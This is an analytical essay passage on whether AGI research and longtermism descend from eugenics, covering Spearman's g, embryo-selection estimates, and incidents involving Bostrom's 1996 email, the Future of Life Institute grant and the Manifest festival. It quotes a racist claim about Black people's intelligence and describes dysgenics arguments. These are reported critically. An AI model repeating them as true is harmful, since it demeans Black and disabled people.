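### General intelligence, from Galton to GPT-4

The second line begins with Galton's belief that mental ability is largely inherited and that scientists could measure it. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, who admired Galton, reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He explained the pattern with a single underlying factor, *g*, for general intelligence. In his model, a pupil's score on test *i* is

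*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*g* + *s*ᵢ

where *λ*ᵢ is how heavily that test draws on *g*, and *s*ᵢ is whatever is specific to the test. Two tests correlate because both draw on *g*. In 1912 Spearman and a colleague, Bernard Hart, suggested that a minimum level of general intelligence might one day be a condition for voting and for having children.

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first practical intelligence test in Paris in 1905 to identify children who needed extra help at school, and Binet objected to treating intelligence as a fixed quantity. But Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman, who brought the test to the United States and made it popular there, both supported eugenics.

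This history became an embarrassment for AI research in March 2023, when a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on early experiments with GPT-4. The team gave the model new problems in mathematics, coding, law and other fields, and concluded that one could reasonably see it as an early and incomplete form of AGI. They took their definition of intelligence from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a 1994 statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson that 51 other academics signed and the *Wall Street Journal* printed.

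The definition itself is harmless. It describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. But the rest of the statement, which Gottfredson wrote to defend IQ research during the row over Charles Murray and Richard Herrnstein's book *The Bell Curve*, put the average IQ of Black Americans about 15 points below that of white Americans and said that genes could be part of the reason. Gottfredson also received research money from the Pioneer Fund, whose first president, Harry Laughlin, wrote the model sterilisation law. The citation therefore connects one of the best-known AI papers of 2023 to the sterilisation laws in very few steps.

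After critics pointed out the source, the Microsoft team revised the paper, replacing the 1994 statement with an informal definition based on reasoning, planning and learning from experience. The findings about GPT-4 stayed the same, because none of the experiments had depended on Gottfredson's claims about people. The episode is therefore poor evidence that eugenic ideas guide AI researchers' work, though it is good evidence that they borrow from IQ research without looking closely at it.

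The word "general" also means different things in the two fields. Spearman's *g* describes differences between people. It is derived from correlations across many test-takers, so it could not be measured if everyone had the same ability. In AGI, "general" refers to how many kinds of task a single system can do, and a machine could be general in that sense even if psychologists gave up on *g*. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter included Gottfredson's definition in a 2007 collection of about seventy definitions of intelligence. Their own definition was an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which has nothing to do with heredity.

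The ambition is also much older than the Extropians. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, based on the assumption that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon were running a program called the General Problem Solver before the decade ended. Anyone claiming that AGI originated in eugenics would need evidence beyond similar vocabulary that these researchers took their goal from Spearman's tradition.

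### Is the bundle a real thing?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, has this older history partly in mind when he calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical". In an email to Religion News Service, he objected that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. He added that it has had little serious intellectual engagement because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the concept is relatively new and increasingly used. Torres also said that the polemics were "in the eye of the beholder", and that a movement so powerful, dangerous and often racist was a good reason to be a bit upset.

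That reply addresses the tone but not the missing strands. A better answer is that the companies matter more than the field's distant history. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) argues that every major company in the race for superintelligence emerged directly from the TESCREAL movement, and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT. This has real support in some cases. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. But "every" is too strong. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and Meta built its first AI laboratory around Yann LeCun, who has long ridiculed fears of extinction.

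Torres's summary of the acronym there begins the history in the late 1980s. The argument about the companies is just as strong when the history starts then and leaves out Huxley and Galton.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticize the TESCREAL grouping from the left. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), they accuse Gebru and Torres of using a conspiracy theory to link advocates of seven different philosophies to eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. They say that the seven philosophies have incompatible tenets and that the left needs its own futurism. They discussed the subject again, including the limits of "bourgeois futurism", in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and used to run the World Transhumanist Association, so he is defending a movement he helped to lead.

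Their point about politics is a good one. Two of the British scientists whom historians count as forerunners of transhumanism, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, were Marxists. But that does not separate the movement from eugenics. In *Daedalus* (1923), Haldane imagined a society that grows its babies outside the womb and selects only a small number of superior people as parents. The label "conspiracy theory" is also unfair to Gebru and Torres, at least on this part of their case. The links among Extropians, rationalists and longtermists are public, and reading the same email list is enough to explain why people have ideas in common, without any secret plan.

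Brennan's objection in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, is more precise and concedes more. Brennan grants that the concept helps outsiders see what opposing camps in Silicon Valley have in common, much as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as though they accepted them all, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

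None of the four shared assumptions concerns heredity, so someone can accept that the bundle exists, as Brennan partly does, and still see no eugenics in it.

Brennan has since told Religion News Service that lumping Andreessen in with the rationalists feels dishonest. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many AI safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make people immortal, and Brennan calls that an important disagreement. Torres regards such divisions as family disputes, in which effective altruists and accelerationists differ over timing but share a goal. Brennan also says that many rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen because their views are very similar in many ways, and compares this to Lutherans hating a different kind of Lutheran most. Brennan and Torres therefore both see an overlap, but they disagree about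 whether it is sinister.

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects more bluntly that anyone can invent a set containing the thing they dislike and some bad things, so an argument of this form could discredit anything. The objection holds for arbitrary sets. The TESCREAL set is less arbitrary because its movements share many members, but that overlap does not make one member responsible for another's views.

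### When an idea's origins count against it

Even if the whole line of descent were proved, that would not by itself show that longtermism is false or wicked. Philosophers call this inference the genetic fallacy, which means judging an idea by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable guide to chemistry, but the structure was right, and other chemists could check it.

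Defenders of effective altruism can commit the fallacy as easily as its critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric to early and mid-twentieth-century theological arguments about determinism and Christian beliefs in a coming golden age. Even if the rhetoric does come from there, that would not settle whether Gebru and Torres's claims about AI companies are true.

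The origin of an idea sometimes matters. If the only reason to believe something is that a certain person said it, learning that the person was unreliable removes that reason. Knowing an idea's origin can also help people look for a bias that has survived. Gebru and Torres use origins in this second way, arguing that the old attitudes persist today, so it is wrong to dismiss their whole argument as a genetic fallacy. But their argument then depends on evidence that the attitudes persist, and Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society cannot substitute for that evidence.

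Modern statistics descends from eugenics far more directly than longtermism does, so it is a useful test of whether such descent discredits a field. Galton developed regression and correlation while studying heredity. Karl Pearson devised the chi-squared test and became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London. Ronald Fisher, who invented the analysis of variance, helped found a eugenics society at Cambridge as a student and later held the same chair. These men wanted better statistics partly to do better eugenics. In 1925 Pearson and Margaret Moul used measurements of Jewish immigrants' children in London to argue against admitting such families.

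University College London took Galton's and Pearson's names off its buildings in 2020, but researchers still use correlation coefficients, because anyone can check the mathematics without trusting Pearson. The mathematician Aubrey Clayton argues that significance testing was shaped by its founders' eugenics and made their prejudices look objective, and that statisticians should abandon it. The persuasive part of his case is that significance tests often mislead researchers, which would be just as serious if the founders had not been eugenicists.

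Critics can fairly reply that longtermism, unlike a theorem, includes judgements about what makes a future good, and that a founder's prejudices can go unnoticed in such judgements but not in a formula. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, may therefore be a better comparison, because it exists to promote certain values and Huxley was its first director-general. In a 1946 pamphlet on its philosophy, he wrote that UNESCO should have the eugenic problem examined, so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable".

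That is a more explicit eugenic purpose than anyone has found in the founding of GiveWell or LessWrong. But in 1950, after Huxley had left, UNESCO published a statement by a panel of scholars who called race less a biological fact than a social myth. People judge the agency by what it went on to do. A movement with no eugenicists in its past can still fail the same test, because ranking people's worth by IQ would be just as objectionable from someone who had never heard of Galton.

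## What have longtermist writers said about genes, intelligence and whose lives count?

The evidence that longtermists rank people by intelligence or usefulness comes largely from four texts: a 2002 paper by Bostrom, a 2014 paper on choosing embryos by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation, and MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Critics usually quote a sentence or two from each. In the quoted passages, none of the writers proposes stopping anyone from having children, and Bostrom ends his 2002 discussion of genetic decline by dismissing the problem. But all four writers treat human ability as a resource for other people, and reading the quotations in context does much less to soften that.

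### Bostrom on "dysgenic" pressures

Bostrom's 2002 paper lists ways humanity might fail to reach its potential. In one group, which he calls "crunches", people survive but progress ends for good. His examples include exhausted resources, a stagnant world government and "dysgenic" pressures (his quotation marks).

In an entry of four short paragraphs in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom suggests that an advanced society may need enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places people who achieve more intellectually seem to have fewer children. He writes that over a long period humans might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species". Torres and other critics quote this passage, which closely resembles Huxley's complaint in 1962 that civilisation was becoming dysgenic.

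Bostrom then gives three reasons not to worry. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, though he adds that nobody knew whether this reflected real gains in ability. Genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intelligence, health and long life. Natural evolution is so slow that other developments "will have made the issue moot" before it has any significant effect. He also thinks crunches are generally much less likely than sudden disasters and should not dominate people's thinking.

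So it is accurate to say that Bostrom listed dysgenic pressures as an existential risk, but misleading to leave out the context. Even in context, he ranked them surprisingly high for something he thought would soon be moot. He explains that he ordered the risks in each group roughly by probability, and he put dysgenic pressures above the possibility that the necessary technology proves too difficult. He also moves from claims about achievement to claims about genes without an argument. Graduates may have fewer children because they spend their twenties studying, and this may not change the population's genes at all.

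Bostrom's second reason for calm is in effect liberal eugenics, offered as a remedy for a decline that the old eugenicists warned about. The racist email he sent in 1996 is some reason to read the entry less charitably. Still, unlike Huxley, who wanted society to act on the supposed decline, Bostrom advised people not to give it much thought.

### Picking one embryo out of ten

Twelve years later, Bostrom returned to parental choice in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). Shulman worked on the paper while he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He and Bostrom considered couples who have in vitro fertilisation (IVF), for whom a clinic could test several embryos, predict the intelligence of each from its DNA, and implant the one with the highest prediction. They concluded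 that this alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years, although large effects could build up over several generations.

The size of the effect depends on how many embryos a couple has and how much the embryos differ. Predicted IQs among one couple's embryos form a bell curve. Let *σ* be its standard deviation, and let *m*(*n*) be the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Compared with implanting an embryo at random, choosing the best of *n* gives an average gain of

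gain = *m*(*n*) × *σ*

For ten embryos, *m* is about 1.54. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on the paper, Shulman and Bostrom used a spread of 7.5 IQ points. The gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, which the blogger compares to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. Two embryos would give 4.2 points and a hundred would give 18.8, so each additional embryo adds less than the last.

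Most of the later disagreement is about the standard deviation of 7.5 points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population. If genes account for half the variance, and half of that genetic variance occurs among children of the same parents, the genetic standard deviation among siblings is 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5. On this reading, a gain of 11.5 points requires the clinic to predict an embryo's genetic potential perfectly.

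In practice, clinics would use a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny statistical effects of many genetic variants. If the score predicts a share *R*² of the variance in IQ, the spread falls to roughly 15 × √(*R*²/2). In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated that the variants such scores use could explain about a third of the variance. That gives an upper bound of around 9 points from choosing among ten embryos, while the best score available in 2016 gave about 3. Gwern then allowed for miscarriages and for embryos that do not survive freezing or fail to implant, and found that the expected gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points in data from two groups of IVF patients.

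Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average, though individual couples could do much better or worse. In large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

The scores have improved since then. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that even the best possible score of this kind would gain only about 6 points from ten embryos, less than the 8 points by which one person's results may differ between two sittings of a test. A newer commercial score may already be close to that. *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, in Aporia, a partisan magazine friendly to this research, reports an effect of about 0.36 when the score compares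 siblings, the relevant comparison for embryos. By the same arithmetic, that is roughly 6 points. A reader's comment at Aporia gives a figure of 7 from the online calculator of Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, assuming the chosen embryo always implants.

Nobody has yet checked these calculations by testing actual children. *Foretelling the Future* (2025) describes polygenic screening as experimental, with most data coming from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) reports that it is not standard care in fertility clinics and that professional societies have warned against using it yet. One reason for caution is that the same gene often influences several traits, so parents who select for one may unintentionally change another, as researchers quoted in USC Dornsife's *Embryo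 selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* point out.

The low estimates are a problem for critics as well as enthusiasts, because if choosing among embryos achieves so little, it is also unlikely to create a genetic upper class. Biopolitical Times' *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams* treats Karavani and colleagues' study as having debunked the whole idea of embryo selection. Gwern, who is enthusiastic about genetic engineering in general, calls simple embryo selection "more or less trivial in consequences".

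### Many generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom also discussed a much more powerful technique called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each cycle might take six months or less, compared with decades for a human generation. Ten rounds would add 115 IQ points if each added 11.5, but the gains would shrink as selection used up the genetic variation.

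Nobody can do this yet, and Shulman and Bostrom saw drawbacks even if someone could. The child would be less closely related to the intended parents, and avoiding inbreeding would require either many donors or a lot of work to remove harmful genes.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow called the same technology "in vitro eugenics". He wrote in his abstract, reproduced in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, that it would amount to "the deliberate breeding of human beings in vitro". The name is hard to dispute, because simple embryo selection picks from the children a couple might have had anyway, while the iterated version is breeding in the ordinary agricultural sense, except that the intermediate generations are never born.

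Selecting embryos for intelligence would not have to be compulsory, and at present few people seem to want even the simple version. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which between 13% and 28% of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, but attitudes changed quickly afterward.

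### Smarter humans to solve AI alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, and MIRI then called an AI that did so "Friendly AI". MIRI had a particular reason to be interested in embryos, because more intelligent people might solve alignment if today's researchers can't. Its *New Paper* (2013) presents iterated embryo selection as possibly one of only two technologies that could raise human intelligence enough to change the odds of success. The other is emulating whole brains on computers.

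However, MIRI did not know whether it would change them for the better. More intelligent people might be wiser and so more likely to get alignment right. They might also build dangerous AI sooner, because building AGI is easier to divide among many researchers than making it safe.

This idea has become more prominent recently. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay on LessWrong, argues for enhancement but estimates smaller gains than Shulman and Bostrom did: about 6 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, with 200 embryos needed to reach 11.5. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an article about Silicon Valley's "growing obsession" with having smarter babies. It featured Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who had worked on AI safety for seven years before concluding that nobody was likely to solve the problem soon. He co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote technology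 for having more intelligent children, who might be able to solve it. Yudkowsky also favours enhancing human intelligence, after an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

The plan depends on the halt because a baby born in 2027 won't turn 25 until 2052, and hardly anyone in AI safety expects to have that long unless governments intervene. So people who support enhancement for this reason mostly want AI development to stop for decades. They are much better examples of AI safety advocates interested in human heredity than of people trying to build AGI for eugenic ends.

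This also weakens the usual defence of liberal eugenics, that parents choose for their own child and not for society. A campaign for smarter children who will rescue humanity from AI has a very demanding social purpose. Bennett and Sparrow's suspicion that the social aim would return looks reasonable here, even though such a campaign can remain entirely voluntary and nobody in it needs to think that less intelligent people matter less.

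### MacAskill's cloned scientists

MacAskill's remarks on engineering people to be researchers concern economic growth and come near the end of a chapter on stagnation. According to Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, he argues that discoveries become harder over time, and that people have fewer children as their countries grow richer. Maintaining the pace of technological progress therefore requires more and more researchers, from a population that may stop growing.

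Biotechnology is one of several ways out he considers. He suggests that cloning scientists with "Einstein-level research abilities" and training the clones from an early age, or genetically engineering humans to be better at research, could make up for a smaller population. In one hostile paraphrase, he offers this as a "solution". The paraphrase leaves out the next few sentences, where he expects legal prohibitions and strong social norms to hinder such methods, especially the most radical ones. He notes that society has already decided against human cloning, "which may well be for the best", because cloning could make bad values more likely to become permanent.

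MacAskill is therefore describing a possibility, and he leans against cloning but does not say the same about genetic engineering. Oddly, his stated worry about cloning is its effect on the world's values, and the passage doesn't mention the interests of a child cloned from a famous physicist and trained for research from nursery school. One reader who was shocked by the partial quotation then saw the full paragraph and decided that it was less awful but still bad, which seems about right.

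### The disability-rights objection

Disability advocates object to selection even when nobody forces parents into it, partly because of the message it sends to people who live with the condition. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, added that parents who reject a future child because of a disability let one trait stand in for a whole person they know nothing else about. Many advocates also hold that much of the hardship of disability comes from buildings, schools and employers, and that society will have less reason to change these if fewer people need the changes.

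This objection applies only partly to selection for intelligence. Parents who screen for a single-gene disease are looking for a particular condition, whereas parents who rank ten embryos by a score may reject one only because another scored higher. A gain of a few points per family would not make any group of people disappear. But a ranking by predicted intelligence puts people with intellectual disabilities at the bottom. The sterilisation laws called such people "feebleminded", and they would understandably take the ranking personally.

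Supporters of parental choice reply that children would be worse off if the state restricted that choice to preserve diversity. Reason's *Choosing Smart Embryos Isn't Immoral* points out that higher intelligence correlates with better health, longer life and economic success. Anomaly (2019) and his co-authors accept that groups benefit from people who think differently, but want light regulation and oppose micromanaging parents' choices.

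This is a good argument against a ban, but it is a weaker answer to someone who would leave the choice with parents and still worries about what happens once most of them choose to test. Schools and insurers might come to treat a disabled child as the result of a decision, and parents who skipped the test might have to explain why.

Some people interested in enhancement share part of this worry. *The vision of Bill Thurston*, another essay on LessWrong, is about a great geometer whose visual impairment may have prompted some of his mathematical insight. It argues that there is no single good direction for genomes, and it opposes laws that would require parents to select against conditions such as deafness, dwarfism or autism. The conclusion is right, but the example is uncomfortable because it defends Thurston's impairment partly by what mathematics gained from it. Most disabled people, like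 most people, will never make a contribution like his, and disability advocates do not think they should have to.

### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

The passage that Torres linked to white supremacy is part of an argument about the indirect effects of helping people, which Beckstead (2013) calls ripple effects in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child may earn more, the parents have more time, and the school can spend its money on something else. Each of these helps other people, who go on to help others. Beckstead thinks the total benefit to later generations could be far greater than the benefit to the child, because economies have grown exponentially for about 200 years.

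If so, the effect of saving a life depends heavily on where the person lives. For this reason, it now seems "more plausible" to him that saving lives in richer, more productive countries is better, other things being equal. He also applies this reasoning to factory farming. He thinks that reducing animals' suffering does little to shape the far future, so he has come to regard it as less important compared with other causes.

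He uses "important" to mean only having good consequences for the world as a whole, and he explicitly sets aside justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice. He also says that he does not have great confidence in the dissertation's main thesis and does not claim that others should, although he thinks most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

In the rebuttal *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, Balwit points out that Beckstead joined Giving What We Can in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty, and founded its first group in the United States. While writing his dissertation, he gave thousands of dollars to anti-poverty work from an income of about $20,000 a year. Balwit also argues that Beckstead considers all lives equal in intrinsic value, and that other things are never equal, because donations go much further in poor countries.

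The point about cost is strong. If saving a life cost $4,000 in a poor country and $4 million in a rich one, saving the life in the rich country would need to have ripple effects a thousand times as valuable before a donor should prefer it. Beckstead could have prevented much of the trouble by adding a sentence saying so.

Beckstead's reasoning also doesn't easily support a racial or genetic ranking, because what counts is a person's surroundings. By his measure, an engineer who moves from Nairobi to Zurich becomes more valuable on arrival. Someone who applied the same test in the year 1200 might well have favoured saving lives in the Islamic world, which was far ahead of Europe in science and engineering. That example also casts doubt on the test, which would have been a poor guide to where the most important innovations of the following centuries would come from, let alone to what would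 matter over the millions of years that interest Beckstead.

The remaining objection is that Beckstead set justice aside. A philosopher can reasonably consider consequences first and justice later. But rich countries owe some of their productivity to colonial rule over poorer ones, and treating that productivity as a reason to save their citizens first adds a further injustice. Beckstead's donations show that he did not act on the comparison, but that doesn't resolve the objection, and a reader with less interest in malaria might act on it.

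### Manheim's reply

David Manheim, who works on existential risk, responded to this kind of criticism in a 2021 post called "Noticing the Skulls". The title refers to a 2017 essay by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who protested that his community already knew the obvious ways a movement like theirs could go wrong and had been warning against them from the beginning.

Manheim concedes more than most defenders do. He says that efforts to avoid existential risk indisputably have racist or eugenic precedents, and that a largely white, educated, Western and male group discussing how to fix everything "should raise flags". He accepts that some proposals for making the world safer could worsen inequality. But he calls the claim that transhumanism is the same as eugenics "farcical", and complains that critics examine longtermism's roots while ignoring its supporters' motives and actions.

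Noticing a danger does little to prevent it unless people then act differently, and Manheim's evidence that they do is mostly that the community debates its critics. He was more persuasive in the discussion that followed. Another effective altruist objected that the accusation of racism made no sense, because human extinction would also be terrible for non-white people, living and not yet born. Manheim replied by imagining a trade in which the West grew faster at the expense of the world's poor, in return for a slightly lower risk of extinction a century from now. He wrote that he would probably accept the trade if it were up to him, but that the heart of the criticism is that "I shouldn't decide for them".

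## Which incidents linked AI safety institutions to racism or eugenics?

Critics also point to things that people in these movements have done, most often to three incidents: a racist email that Bostrom wrote as a student, a grant that the Future of Life Institute offered to a foundation run by Swedish far-right editors, and a 2024 conference in Berkeley whose guests included several people known for their views on race or eugenics. These incidents are good evidence that some institutions around AI safety were careless about racism or tolerated it, but very weak evidence that AI safety research has a eugenic purpose, since none of them involved that research.

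### Bostrom's email and his apology

In 1996 Bostrom joined a discussion on the Extropian mailing list about offensive ways of communicating. His example was the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites", which he said he liked and thought was true. According to *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, he then wrote that he had begun to doubt he would have "much success with most people if I speak like that", because most people would take the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he spelled out using a racial slur.

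The email sat in the list's archive for 26 years. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published it himself in *Apology for an Old Email*. He said he had heard that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material, and that he wanted to pre-empt a smear campaign. He called the email disgusting, said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it, and apologised again. The Daily Beast and other outlets soon reported the story.

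For many readers the apology made things worse. Bostrom rejected the slur without reservation, but he was less clear about the email's claim. He wrote that the email did not represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with his statement in it that he thought the sentence was true. He called it a moral travesty that unequal access to schooling, food and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity, and he listed charities he had supported, such as GiveDirectly and the Black Health Alliance. But he took no position on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, saying only that it was not his area and that he would leave the debate to people who knew more.

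Some readers took this as honest agnosticism, and others as a sign that he still half believed what he had written. It would have been unremarkable as a general statement about genetics, but in an apology for calling Black people stupid, he most needed to settle whether he still believed that, and the statement reopened the question.

He also brought up eugenics, which the quoted parts of the 1996 email do not mention. He said he did not support it "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening and some kinds of enhancement. This matches his published work. Discussing eugenics in the same document as the email made it much easier for critics to treat his views on embryos and his old remark about race as one subject.

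The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum, condemned Bostrom's words as "recklessly flawed and reprehensible". One member of the movement, a Nigerian living in Britain, thought slightly better of Bostrom for not pretending to hold more acceptable views, while others found the apology evasive and painful to read. Another suggested that longtermists publish an open letter saying, among other things, that forcing reproductive changes on people is awful.

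The chair of Oxford's philosophy faculty board told students in an email that she was "appalled and upset", according to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*. The university investigated and reported to Bostrom on 10 August 2023. In the extract he added to his apology, the university says it does not consider him a racist and believes his apology was sincere.

### The closing of the Future of Humanity Institute

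Eight months later, in April 2024, Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom's Oxford professorship also ended in 2024, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. Newspaper coverage of the closure mentioned the email and the institute's ties to effective altruism, so readers could easily conclude that Oxford had closed it because of one or the other.

Neither the institute nor Oxford gave that reason. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy. It said the faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Oxford said only that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Habryka recalls hearing about the freeze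 second-hand and expecting the closure for a year or two.

If the freeze began in 2020, an email that became widely known in 2023 cannot have caused it. The email may still have mattered at the end, by giving a faculty already tired of the institute another reason not to rescue it. A university can also clear a professor of racism and still be embarrassed by him. But this is a guess about motives, and nobody has produced a document or witness to support it.

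### The Future of Life Institute and Nya Dagbladet

Four days after Bostrom's apology, the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo reported that the Future of Life Institute had promised $100,000 to a foundation that the editors of *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right news site, were setting up. The institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, had signed the letter promising the money. The institute became far better known two months later, when it published the open letter calling for a pause in AI training.

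Expo describes *Nya Dagbladet* as pro-Nazi for several reasons. On Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2020, the editor-in-chief, Markus Andersson, published an editorial disputing the number of Jews killed. Before the 2022 Swedish election, another editor urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group. The site also supports "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories.

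The promise became public because Andersson used it in an official application. County officials doubted that the foundation could survive on its starting capital of about $9,500, so in early September 2022 he told them that an American foundation had approved $100,000. They replied that they could not count money he had not yet received, but they registered the foundation on 20 October, which met the condition for payment in Tegmark's letter.

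Both sides agree that the institute never paid. The institute says it looked further into the applicant, found that *Nya Dagbladet* endorsed ethnopluralism, and rejected the proposal in November, about a month before Expo first contacted it.

When Expo asked Tegmark about the grant in mid-December, he wrote, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." Expo then showed him the letter with his signature, and he stopped replying. The institute's lawyers wrote to Expo shortly before Christmas. The institute later said that Tegmark's mother had died on the day Expo contacted him, which makes his silence easier to understand.

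The fullest explanation is in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023). The institute says its process has seven steps and that this proposal passed the fourth, in which it tells the applicant that it intends to make a grant. It rejected the proposal at the fifth step, further checks, before offering a contract. By this account, the letter was a non-binding statement of intent that the applicant had requested.

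That is probably legally correct. But the letter said the institute "has approved a grant", and anyone who received it would have expected the money. Tegmark's denial was therefore misleading, even if by December he was thinking of a proposal he had already turned down.

To explain how a neo-Nazi sympathiser got through the four steps, the institute says that it classified the site as right of centre and critical of the establishment, and noticed that it opposed stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. Tegmark told VICE World News that the site played down its extremism, and that people now use such labels so casually that many accusations turn out to be doubtful. His second remark suggests a habit of discounting warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's claim that it was unaware of how extreme the site was.

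The institute's one decent excuse was that the Swedish state had given *Nya Dagbladet* about $30,000 in press support in 2021. It cited this support in its first public statement, where it also objected to Expo's "pro-Nazi" label. Within days it dropped the objection and said that further investigation had confirmed its decision to reject the proposal.

Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, wrote for *Nya Dagbladet*, and the site promoted his podcast, on which Tegmark had been a guest. The institute says that Shapiro worked for the site unpaid, that the proposal contained no money for him, and that he cut his ties after the revelations. It is less clear how a small Swedish news site came to ask an American AI nonprofit for money. Expo could not establish that Shapiro played any part, though an introduction through him is the obvious guess.

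Afterwards the institute promised to learn more about unfamiliar applicants before telling them it intended to fund them. The affair looks like bad vetting, possibly made worse by a family connection. If the institute had sympathised with *Nya Dagbladet*'s politics, it would have had little reason to cancel the grant before any journalist had called.

### The guests at Manifest

Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, which let people bet on future events. The company Manifold Markets and the charity Manifund organised the 2024 festival at Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, owns Lighthaven and also hosts AI safety researchers and conferences there.

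On 16 June 2024, a week after the festival, the *Guardian* published a report by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston under the headline "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". FTX was Bankman-Fried's bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. The speakers named in the report included:

- Richard Hanania, a political writer who had published racist articles under a pseudonym years earlier and has since disowned them
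- Jonathan Anomaly, one of the philosophers who wrote *Can 'eugenics' be defended?*
- Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded a company that tests embryos
- Razib Khan, a writer on genetics

Daniel HoSang, a professor of American studies at Yale, told the *Guardian* that the ties between some Silicon Valley investors, effective altruism and "a kind of neo-eugenics" were "subtle but unmistakable". He thought they shared a belief that people are bundles of human capital.

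In *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024), Austin Chen replied for the organisers by listing all 57 featured speakers, most of whom had drawn no objections. Chen had invited about two-thirds of the special guests and took responsibility for them. He had asked Hanania because Hanania ran a forecasting competition with Manifold and had defended prediction markets to a US regulator. Anomaly had impressed him with a talk on embryo screening. Chen's co-founder had invited Hsu and Khan. Chen found some of Hanania's Twitter posts distasteful, but he cared more that speakers had something to add than that they had "no skeletons in their closet".

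The organisers also told the *Guardian* that they had not invited anyone to talk about race and IQ. That may well be true, but they knew they were inviting controversial people. Hanania's invitation the year before had already caused a backlash, and Chen had written a post defending it. A couple of months before the 2024 festival, Chen and his colleagues discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. His solution was to look for additional guests who were "warm, kind and gracious".

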